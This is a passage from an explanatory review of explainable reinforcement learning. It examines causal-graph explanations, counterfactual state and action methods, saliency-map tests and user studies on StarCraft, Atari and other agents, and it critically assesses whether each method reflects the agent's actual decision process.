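The matching graph has an arrow from fruit to vitamin C and another from vitamin C to scurvy. It has no arrow from fruit to scurvy, because fruit affects scurvy only through vitamin C.

An intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. If the ship's doctor makes everyone eat fruit, "fruit" becomes true for every sailor, whatever they would have chosen. Comparing sailors who eat fruit with those who don't is less reliable. Officers may eat more fruit and also get better food overall, which would make rank a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

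We can also use the model to work out what would have happened under different conditions. If a sailor ate no fruit and fell ill, the second equation implies that he lacked vitamin C, and the first then implies that he had no other source of it. If we keep the absence of another source fixed and change "fruit" to true, the equations predict that he would have stayed healthy.

### How a graph becomes an answer

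*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adapted these models to agents. In its action influence model, every arrow is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The paper's main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training soldiers called marines, and attacking. Barracks produce marines, and supply depots raise the limit on how many marines the player can have.

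A person draws the graph. One chain runs from supply depots to army size, then to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which are the reward variables. The equations are fitted by regression on the steps the agent saves while it learns. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for building depots.

The method answers "Why did the agent do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. The complete chain may be too long to read, so the method keeps only the variable the action changes directly, the reward variables and the variables just before them. The depot chain is short enough that the method keeps all of it.

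A "why not" question needs a second chain and a comparison. Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The method takes the current values of the variables and uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which barracks would be the better choice:

| Variable | Current value | Simulated value for building barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
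| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the answer mentions only depots. A template turns this into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the depot counts, 1 and 3, so the user doesn't learn that barracks would supposedly become the better choice at three depots.

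### Adding the agent's choice and its next move

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers note that this method's equations model the environment rather than the policy. The answers therefore describe the benefits of an action but not what led the agent to choose it.

The revised method fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded states and actions, with only as many leaves as there are actions. To answer a "why" question, it takes the tests on the path to the chosen action and keeps those whose variables also lie on that action's causal chain. To answer a "why not" question, it moves a tested value just across its threshold and checks whether the tree now picks the other action. In the StarCraft example, the path to "build a supply depot" tests whether the army has at most five units and whether there are more than two barracks.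 The agent has three barracks, and lowering that number to 1.99 makes the tree switch to building barracks, so the answer contrasts three barracks with 1.99.

The other addition came from 240 explanations of StarCraft agents written by 30 people, who often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, rain from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft, building barracks enables the agent to train marines.

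A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, learns from recordings to predict this later, or "distal", action. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it also lies on the causal chain. For example, the first model's explanation for why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks was that this gives it more units, with the goal of destroying the enemy. The distal version adds that the army is below its best size and that training a marine enables an attack.

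Both versions can also predict what the agent will do next. The original version calculates how much each equation would change its variable and predicts the action with the biggest effect. The new version uses the tree to predict the action. The table shows how often each was right when the equations were fitted with the best of three kinds of regression.

| Task | Causal equations | Decision tree |
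|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree did better on every task, though only barely in Lunar Lander. It is still a surrogate, so these figures measure its fidelity to the agent's choices but don't show how the network reaches them. The tree also learned from steps saved throughout training, including choices the agent made when it was only partly trained. The purpose given in each answer still comes from the hand-drawn graph.

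### Learning the arrows from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need to draw the graph. Their method still needs a list of variables, but it finds the arrows in records of the agent's play. Let u be all the current state and action variables, and let u₋ᵢ be the same list without variable i. The method draws an arrow from uᵢ to a next-step variable vⱼ exactly when

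P(vⱼ | u) ≠ P(vⱼ | u₋ᵢ).

There is an arrow from uᵢ to vⱼ only if uᵢ helps to predict vⱼ even when all the other variables are known. In a StarCraft task where the agent has to produce marines, the number of supply depots correlates with time because it rises as the game goes on. But once we know the current number of depots and the agent's action, knowing the time doesn't help to predict the next number, so there is no arrow from time to depots.

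Neural networks then learn the equations, with weights that show how much each variable matters under a given action. To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps and searches for paths that lead to a reward. In one example, the agent builds depots, increasing their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three. After four steps there are 6 new marines, each worth a reward of 1. The short explanation is that building depots leads to 6 marines four steps later.

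Yu and colleagues tested the accuracy of the arrows in an artificial environment that they designed to produce misleading correlations. It had five state variables, four possible actions and known rules. Their method recovered 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly. Searching for a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0 per cent, and using the networks' weights without the independence tests recovered 90.0 per cent. In the marine task, the version without the tests did produce an arrow from time to depots.

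That is a good result on a very small problem that fits the method's assumptions. One assumption is that the next-step variables are independent of one another, given the current state and action. Another is faithfulness, meaning that two effects never cancel so exactly that a real dependence disappears from the data.

The arrows also depend on what the agent has tried. In the marine task, the method found no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having explored too little. In Lunar Lander, no variable appeared to affect whether the craft came to rest, again because there was too little data to detect an effect. Yu and colleagues also concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the agent's policy, but an arrow that is missing for lack of data is no evidence about the agent's priorities.

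### Causes in the environment and causes in the network

The arrows in these models mostly describe how actions change the environment and lead to reward. To explain why an agent acted, a model would have to describe what made the agent's network choose the action, so a model that is entirely right about the environment can still explain the agent's choice incorrectly.

The original "why" answers depend only on the causal graph and the current values of its variables, not on the agent's policy. If an agent chose among its four actions at random and happened to build a supply depot, the explanation would still be that it did so to have more depots, with the goal of destroying the enemy. Because the search through the graph continues until it reaches a reward, even a mistake is explained as serving a sensible purpose.

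*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that also tests new algorithms, reports a less artificial case. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart using four physical measurements, such as the pole's angle, and eight extra inputs that hinted at the best action. It scored 416 out of 500. When the extra inputs became random noise, its score fell to 15. An agent that never received the extra inputs scored 500 in both conditions.

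A correct causal model of the cart would explain a push to the left the same way for both agents: the push moves the cart, which straightens the pole and earns reward. This is true of the cart in every condition, but it is an incomplete explanation of the first agent's choice because it leaves out the hints, without which that agent could hardly balance the pole.

The survey blurs this distinction. Its explanation method learns a function s′ = f(s, a), which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then ranks the inputs by how strongly a small change in each would alter the prediction. On the cart, the pole's angle and the cart's position rank above irrelevant variables. But f contains no policy, so the method would presumably produce much the same ranking for the agent that relied on hints. The survey nevertheless claims that causal explanations "faithfully reflect agent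 reasoning", on the grounds that they come from the decision-making model itself.

Yu and colleagues have a better argument for a link between their world model and the agent's decisions. They use the model to generate practice data for the agent, so it helps to shape the policy. But a separate policy network picks the actions, and it may rely on something the explanation leaves out, such as the clock. Time doesn't produce supply depots, so the method is right to omit an arrow from time to depots. However, the agent receives the time as an input and builds more depots as the game goes on, so its network may well use the clock to decide when to build.

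Different experiments are needed to check each kind of claim:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Building depots leads to more marines | Build depots and see what happens in the game |
| The agent builds depots when it has few | Change the number of depots and see what the agent does |
| A certain value inside the network makes it build depots | Change that value while the network runs |

The second kind of experiment is close to the method proposed in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), which looks for simple causes of an agent's behaviour, such as a preference for green apples over red ones, and deliberately leaves aside the neural details. Only the last experiment, an activation intervention, tests a cause inside the network. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) argue that a truthful explanation must account for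 the decision-maker's own computational process. By that standard, even an accurate causal model of the environment is incomplete.

### Missing variables and assumed purposes

Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of the graph's arrows by hand is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the result can be tested against data. This is reasonable for nine variables, but they acknowledge in the distal paper that hand-drawing may become infeasible in larger domains. Explanations also can't mention a variable that the person drawing the graph didn't think to include.

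A missing variable can also create false arrows. Suppose signs of an enemy attack make the agent build barracks and also train marines from the barracks it already has. If the graph has no variable for those signs, some of their effect on the number of marines will look like an effect of the new barracks.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, explicitly assume that their data include every relevant variable. They studied MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game, and reduced each map to a count of each type of unit. For every pair of counts, they estimated how one affects later changes in the other while holding the rest fixed, and drew an arrow if the effect was clearly above or below zero. They also included the time during training, to avoid treating things as cause and effect when they merely happen at the same stage of the game. But the counts omit the units' positions, which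 surely affect which units destroy which.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the link between arrows and single actions, because many units act at once. They argue that an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base would always be present, so a viewer would learn little about strategy from it. Their arrows reflect both the rules of the game and the habits of the players. In one graph, two types of friendly unit each reduce the number of the other. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the agent's production priorities, but it could also come from the limited resources that both types require.

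Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs by predicting the agent's actions from the variables with arrows pointing to them. The predictions were right 86.0 per cent of the time in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 80.3 per cent for an ordinary decision tree. In CartPole the tree did better, with 94.1 per cent compared with 91.4 per cent for the graphs. The test left out states in which the graph had no arrows leading to the action. They describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, which are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations.

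The hardest assumption to check is that the agent acts in order to bring about the effect in the model. An action usually has several effects, and training may have reinforced it for any mixture of them. Building a supply depot, for example, uses up money, adds a building to the base and raises the limit on the army. The original prediction test relies on the assumption that the agent acts for the modelled effect, because its prediction is always the action with the biggest one. These predictions were 94.7 per cent accurate in StarCraft II but far less accurate in Taxi and Lunar Lander, yet the explanations are worded just as confidently in all three. The explanations did help people predict the StarCraft agent's moves, but a plausible purpose can do that even if the network never represents it.

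*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explicitly makes a related assumption, that a structural causal model correctly represents the agent's own model of the world. Under that assumption, one can use the agent's past behaviour to derive mathematical limits on what it could do in unfamiliar environments. An accurate graph of StarCraft doesn't show that the assumption holds, because the agent's network may represent the game differently, or may only have learned which action to take in which situation.

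## What would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise?

A counterfactual explanation describes what happens when someone alters part of a situation, such as the number of supply depots in a game of StarCraft. Researchers change three different things:

- the state, to find a similar situation in which the agent picks another action
- the action, to see what would have followed from another move
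- the policy, to see what a different controller would have done in the agent's place

### One step left, three kinds of change

Take the short-sighted agent in the Treasure Grid (γ = 0.3), which steps left from column 2 onto the small treasure. Suppose its network also receives the positions of the treasures and makes the best move for its discount factor on any board. The small treasure is worth 1.00 to it and the large one 0.27. Each of these changes would make it step right:

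| Change to the state | Value of small treasure | Value of large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Move the agent one square right, to column 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Move the large treasure two squares closer, to column 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Remove the small treasure | – | 0.27 |

If we measure a change by the number of squares something moves, the smallest change that makes the agent act differently is moving the agent itself. The same move isn't enough for the agent trained with clipped rewards, which turns right only from column 4, so we can tell the two faults apart by their nearest counterfactual states.

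To change the action instead, we force each agent one step right and then let it choose its own actions. The short-sighted agent keeps going and collects 10. The other agent turns back for the small treasure.

To change the policy, we replace the short-sighted agent with one that has γ = 0.99. The new agent walks right from the start and collects 10. This shows the owner how much a better agent would collect, but not why the short-sighted one goes left.

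### Generating altered screens

For an agent that plays from the screen, the state is an image. The task is to find an image s′ that minimises

d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′,

where s is the real screen, d measures how far apart two screens are, and a′ is the action the user asks about. Altering pixels directly is risky, because changes too small for a person to see can switch a network's choice. Researchers therefore train other networks to draw the altered screen. Saulières found only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states.

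Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train an encoder to compress the screen into 16 numbers. A second network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, while the encoder learns to prevent it from doing so. The numbers should then describe only the parts of the screen that don't affect the agent's choice. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so changing the probabilities should change only the parts of the screen that affect the choice.

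Simply setting the probability of a′ to 1 can produce unnatural images, so Olson and colleagues look for more typical probabilities. They compress the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer into a code z. Starting from the code z₀ of the real screen, they search for

z* = argmin { ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)) }.

The first term keeps the code close to the original. The second term falls as the probability of the wanted action, π(z, a′), rises. The generator then draws the screen using the action probabilities for z*. In one example from Space Invaders, the altered screen lacks one enemy, and the agent's action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

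Neither term includes the rules of the game, so the altered screens can break them. One altered Seaquest screen showed two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear. Saulières reproduces a screen made with this method that is meant to show when the agent would move Ms. Pac-Man left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it.

The agent may also not choose a′ when it receives the finished image, because the search takes place among compressed activations and nothing forces that choice. Nobody could spot this fault by looking at the image. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed such images back to five agents in *GANterfactual-RL*, only 17 to 28 per cent of the images produced the intended action, depending on the agent.

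Their own method treats the problem as translation between sets of images, like software that turns pictures of horses into zebras. Each set holds the screens on which the agent chooses a particular action. The generator has to meet three requirements:

- The new screen must look like a real one.
- A classifier trained to recognise the agent's choices must assign the screen to a′.
- Translating the screen back must recover the original, which discourages needless changes.

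The method needs only screens and the agent's actions, not its activations. The images it generates led the agent to choose the intended action 46 to 70 per cent of the time. Part of the gain came from cleaner training data. For one agent, success fell from 59 to 45 per cent when Huber and colleagues skipped steps such as removing duplicate screens and balancing the actions.

Even with this method, at least three in ten images fail to make the agent choose the action they are labelled with. The test also differs from real play. These agents receive four successive frames so that they can detect movement, but the generator draws only one frame, which the researchers copied four times. A successful image therefore shows what the agent would do in a scene where nothing has just moved.

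### Searching for states that can occur

One way to avoid impossible states is to search only among states that the agent can reach. RACCER does this in a simulator, and ranks states higher if they are few actions away, if the agent's policy is likely to reach them, and if randomness in the environment is unlikely to prevent that. One version searches forward from the present state. Another goes back a few steps and tries different actions from there.

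Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared three versions of RACCER with a form of GANterfactual-RL adapted to numerical inputs. The agent moved bikes between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. 82 per cent of the states GANterfactual-RL generated obeyed basic rules, such as that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity, compared with all of RACCER's, which came from the simulator. But RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while GANterfactual-RL took under a millisecond after many hours of training. The comparison accepted any change of action, so a state in which the agent moved six bikes instead of five would have counted as a counterfactual.

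### Running the world model backwards

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, start from the action the user expected. Their agent already has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They train a second one, a reverse world model, on the same experience with the order of time reversed. It estimates

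P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ),

the probability of each earlier state given the later state and the action between them. The forward model predicts where the expected action would have led. The reverse model then generates a state from which that action leads there, and the user sees this as the state the agent "should have been in".

Singh and colleagues trained agents to gather ingredients and make coffee in a small simulated world. They deliberately kept the layout fixed during training, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated pictures were meant to show what the agent had expected to find.

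The forward model starts from the real state, so a perfect reverse model could return that state unchanged. The pictures presumably differ from reality because the reverse model was trained only on the original layout and fills it in. This suits agents that fail because something has moved, but would be less useful for an agent that makes a bad choice in a familiar room.

The reverse model also learns to reproduce earlier states, not to make the agent choose the expected action. Singh and colleagues tested pictures of the generated states on people but didn't measure how often the agent would take the expected action in those states.

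### Replaying events with different actions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a tool that shows the real outcome of an agent's action alongside the outcome of an alternative. At each step, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for the rest of a short clip, and then returns to the real course of events. On a simulated motorway, viewers see the real car and a red copy that drives away from it. The clip must be long enough to show the consequences of the action but short enough to leave out the effects of later decisions. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explicitly answer the "why" question. Viewers have to infer the agent's preferences from the alternatives it did not choose.

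Another approach searches for a better course of events. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask how much better a recorded run could have gone if at most k of its actions had been different. Let h(s, r, c) be the best total reward available from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. When nothing happens by chance,

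h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a) + h(s′, r − 1, c), max over b ≠ a of [R(s, b) + h(s″, r − 1, c − 1)] }.

Here a is the recorded action at that step, b is any other action, R is the immediate reward, and s′ and s″ are the states that a and b lead to. Replacing the recorded action uses up one change and keeping it uses none, so when c = 0 the recorded action has to be kept.

Suppose an agent in the Treasure Grid starts in column 2 and dithers: right, left, right, left. It then runs out of time with nothing. We add up rewards without discounting and work backwards from the last step:

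| Square | Steps left | Recorded move | Best total, no changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 5 | 1 | Left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Column 4 | 2 | Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Column 2 | 2 | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column 3 | 3 | Left | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Column 2 | 4 | Right | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The bottom row is the start of the run. With two changes, the agent turns both left moves into right moves and reaches the large treasure. With one change, it can at best collect the small treasure, by going left either immediately or on the third step. The advice therefore depends on k, the number of changes allowed. It is to go left when k is 1 and to keep going right when k is 2.

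Chance makes the replay harder to define. If a patient got worse after one kind of therapy session, the probabilities of improvement don't determine whether the same patient would have got worse after another kind. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore assume a particular structural causal model. In its replays, a different outcome can occur only if the changed circumstances raise its probability relative to that of the observed outcome. They acknowledge that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on this model.

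They applied the method to records of 73 patients with depression, whose human therapists had chosen a theme for each session. With three sessions changed, the model predicted an average improvement of more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients, though for one patient it predicted 9.5 per cent. The algorithm repeatedly replaced sessions on cognitive restructuring with sessions on behavioural activation, particularly when the depression began to worsen. A researcher from the original clinical trial thought this was sensible. Because of chance, no single sequence was best, but with up to four changes the method gave an average of fewer than ten different sequences per patient.

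Counting changes makes little sense for insulin doses, which can differ by any amount. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two sequences as

D = Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where aᵢ is the original action at step i, aᵢ′ is its replacement, and the small number δ prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.1 to 0.2 units adds about 1 to the distance, but raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 adds only about 0.1. They train a new policy to earn a high reward while keeping D small. In one example, an hour of treatment had earned a reward of 12.8, and the altered doses earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. The altered plan also followed a fixed rule for low blood sugar.

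Training doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Lunar Lander, Dong and colleagues found a better sequence for 81 per cent of test runs, compared with 61 per cent when they ran the original policy again. The figure dropped to 31 per cent with a rule that switched the engines off whenever the craft's sideways speed was low. Each test set had only 12 short runs.

### Replacing the controller

People don't always have a particular action in mind. An operator may want to know what would have happened if the controller had been more cautious. Kim and colleagues use a language model to turn such a request into a number α and then smooth the agent's actions:

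new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

If the agent raises a pump's voltage from 4 to 6, setting α to 0.5 raises it only to 5. Values of α above 1 exaggerate the agent's changes.

The language model can also write a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings. The system simulates this controller and plots the result beside the agent's. The comparison helps an engineer decide whether the agent is worth having, but it does little to explain the agent's decisions, because simulating the new controller doesn't involve the agent's network.

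### Putting saliency maps to the test

Claims about what an agent would do in other situations often rest on saliency maps. In Breakout, for example, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall, or tunnel, lets the ball through to the top. A saliency map that highlights the tunnel doesn't show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. An agent that had learned this would also aim at a tunnel elsewhere in the wall, which the map doesn't test.

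Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers that used these maps and found 46 claims about agents. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experiments. Some claims were too vague to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

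Atrey and colleagues restated such claims in a standard form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain concept, which produces a certain behaviour. They then tested the claims by changing the game. Many saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which creates images the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games, to move the objects themselves and redraw the screen correctly. They preferred changes that preserved the concept in question, such as shifting the whole wall sideways, and warned against "fat-hand" changes, which accidentally alter something else that matters.

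They tested three claims, using maps based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

If the saliency map for Breakout shows that the agent recognises tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the wall of bricks moves. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's location.

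In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. Performance fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died sooner, but the salience of the score followed much the same pattern. The agent did depend on the score, as the saliency map suggested, but the map gave almost no indication of how much each change would reduce performance.

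**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** The apparent increase in enemies' salience as they approached the player was largely an illusion. Across 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and salience was weak for all five enemies and had no consistent direction. Moving enemies closer or further away had no clear effect on their salience either.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. A bright region can suggest an experiment, but the experiment still has to be run. Later work on counterfactuals cites this result as a reason to look beyond saliency maps. Olson and colleagues still display similar highlights beside their altered screens, however, to help people find the differences.

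The study covered two games and one training algorithm. In the tunnel and enemy tests, it also measured changes in the maps rather than in the agent's moves. The brightness of the maps could vary whether the agent aimed at tunnels everywhere or only at those on the right. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on inferring behaviour from the maps than on the behaviour itself.

### What a valid counterfactual proves

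If an altered state changes the agent's action, anyone who can run the network can confirm this from its input and output. The explanation people draw from that result is less certain.

All three changes in the first table make the short-sighted agent go right, and each suggests a different reason why it went left: where it was standing, how far away the large treasure was, or the presence of the small one. If we measure the changes by squares moved, we favour the first explanation. If we count the objects changed, all three changes are equally small. The agent is the same in both cases, so the choice between explanations depends on how someone defined the distance between the original situation and the changed one.

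Huber and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man agent that avoids the shortest route to a pill. When the ghost is removed, the agent takes that route, which they interpret as a sign that it is afraid of the ghost. The change shows that the ghost's presence affects the choice, but the network might be responding to danger or to anything on that route. A second counterfactual, such as replacing the ghost with a blue one that Pac-Man can safely eat, could help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent still avoids the route, danger is a less likely reason.

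More tests of this kind can rule out more explanations, but they all compare inputs with actions. Like surrogate trees, they can't distinguish two networks that respond the same way to every change in input, because any counterfactual state that is valid for one is also valid for the other. A researcher has to examine or change the networks' activations to tell them apart.

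## Do explanations help people predict and judge agents?

An explanation may help someone work with an agent even if it doesn't show how the agent's network computes its choices. To test this, researchers usually give one group an explanation and another group a different one or none, then ask both the same questions about the agent. Participants may have to predict its next action, choose the better of two agents or work out why one failed. Each task has a right answer, but what counts as right varies more than is apparent from the results.

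### Predicting the next action

In two-hour laboratory sessions, Anderson and colleagues showed 124 students with no training in AI an agent playing a small strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quarters of the map. Participants predicted its target and then saw what it did. The control group saw only the agent's move, while the other groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both for that move.

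At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored higher than the control group (p = 0.005), and this difference explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the two groups' scores. Everyone who saw reward bars also scored higher than everyone who didn't, but the effect was smaller (p = 0.012, 5 per cent of the variation). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086, 2 per cent). Only eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking friendly units even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen the bars.

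No group's predictions, however, improved over the 14 decisions, and the explanation that helped most changed from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the control group were right without any help. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars got one of these two wrong, apparently because the agent's own health was crucial and the bars didn't show how much weight the agent gave it. People could evidently know that the agent maximised its future score without knowing which target it would therefore attack.

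An early test in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also asked people to predict moves from saliency maps, which highlighted whole objects in Pac-Man. In one example, 60 per cent of the people with maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the pellets, but someone who knows the game might well predict that from the pellets alone.

Studies based on StarCraft II are more encouraging. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly among several kinds of explanation, then asked them to predict the agent's action in eight situations. Four of these used a causal chain that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. People given causal explanations predicted better than people told only that an action was likely to increase some relevant variable. However, this result is hard to interpret because an explanation could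 raise scores just by making people more cautious. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16, while someone who guessed among the agent's four actions would average 4.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested causal explanations again and counted only correct answers. Each of 90 crowd workers did three tasks, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Distal explanations add a later action that the current action makes possible. Each task had four questions, with three actions to choose from and an "I don't know" option.

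| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three tasks, but they clearly beat causal explanations only in the building task, by 31 percentage points (p < 0.001). Causal explanations did worse than the earlier study suggested they would. They significantly beat no explanation only in the fighting task (p = 0.019), and that test treats 120 answers as independent, although 30 people gave four each. A test that compares people's scores instead gives p = 0.056.

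Participants in the building task had to say what they should do next to help the agent, so the large gain there is not really about prediction. Success depended on building things in the right order, and an explanation that names the upcoming action may have supplied part of that order.

### Following a tree by hand

Qian and Zhao gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them to work out the agent's action in four situations. A decision tree should make prediction easy because the reader only has to follow its tests, but nobody knows what this tree's inputs stand for. They are 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen.

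In one of the paper's worked examples of reading such a tree, feature 12 is about 8,494, below the threshold of 14,173, so the reader goes left. Feature 4 is 531, below 2,305, and feature 2 is 5,753, below 6,695, so the reader goes left twice more and reaches action 7. A reader can get this right just by comparing numbers, without knowing what feature 12 is or where the ghosts are.

Qian and Zhao marked the answers against the tree's output, not the network's, so a high score shows that people can read the tree. How well they could predict the network from it depends on the tree's fidelity, because even a perfect reader is right about the network only as often as the tree is. A perfect reader of their Road Runner tree would be wrong about the agent nearly half the time. Even with perfect fidelity, readers would learn what the network does but not how it computes its output. Qian and colleagues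 use the same task in their follow-up study.

Every participant in Qian and Zhao's study had the tree, so the study can't show whether they would have done as well by watching the game. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared two kinds of explanation. Participants answered ten questions about a small Pac-Man game using a tree made by a version of VIPER, and ten using pictures of strategic states, which are intermediate situations that the agent tends to pass through. Participants found very few of the pictures unclear. But the researchers had first shown them an example of each kind and suggested how to reason about it, so the result partly reflects how well people applied that advice.

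### Choosing between agents

People can compare two agents without being able to predict their every action. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), people watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on "hint pixels", dots that the researchers had added to the screen. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7 per cent of viewers thought this agent mainly used the ball. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7 per cent said it used the hints, and 58.1 per cent judged the other agent's strategy to be more robust. Everyone saw the ordinary videos first, so some of the change may have come from watching a second time, but viewers who changed their minds generally mentioned the dots.

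The Frogger experiment by Amitai and Amir avoided this problem by showing each participant only one kind of summary. Its three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Clips of the agents' disagreements had a clearer advantage over separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries for the two pairs that included the best agent (p < 0.0001 for both) than for the pair with similar scores (p = 0.018).

Results like these may depend on the particular clips as well as the method. In Amitai and Amir's second experiment, with driving agents, disagreement clips had one significant advantage (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane. Different recordings might have removed the advantage.

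Which agent is better also depends on the measure. Huber and colleagues had people compare three Pac-Man agents and checked their answers against both score and survival time. The agent trained to avoid ghosts had the lowest average score (944 points, against 2,036 for the highest) but survived about nine times as long as either of the others.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The largest gains come from a test of failure diagnosis. Singh and colleagues showed 70 people recruited online videos of the team's coffee-making agents failing in four scenarios, each with one change in the agent's surroundings. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, such as one saying the object had moved, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

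All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. For the 37 people in the treatment group, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse world model of what the agent had expected to see. The other 33 had no such pictures.

| Change | With pictures | Without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% | 11.9 |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% | 12.8 |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% | 4.4 |
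| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% | 7.0 |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% | 5.1 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups. All the differences are statistically significant. People spent about three and a half minutes on each scenario with or without the pictures, and those who had them reported a lower workload.

The task suited the explanation unusually well, though. The generated pictures tend to reproduce the original layout from the agents' training, so participants could find the cause by comparing two images. The control group never saw the original layout. They might have done just as well with an ordinary picture of it, which requires no world model. The experiment shows that people can use such pictures to spot what has changed around an agent, but it didn't test whether they can find a fault in the agent itself.

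The ASQ-IT study did test that, by planting a fault in a driving agent. The students who could search for clips were not shown the right answer and had to form and test their own guesses.

### Showing more than one explanation

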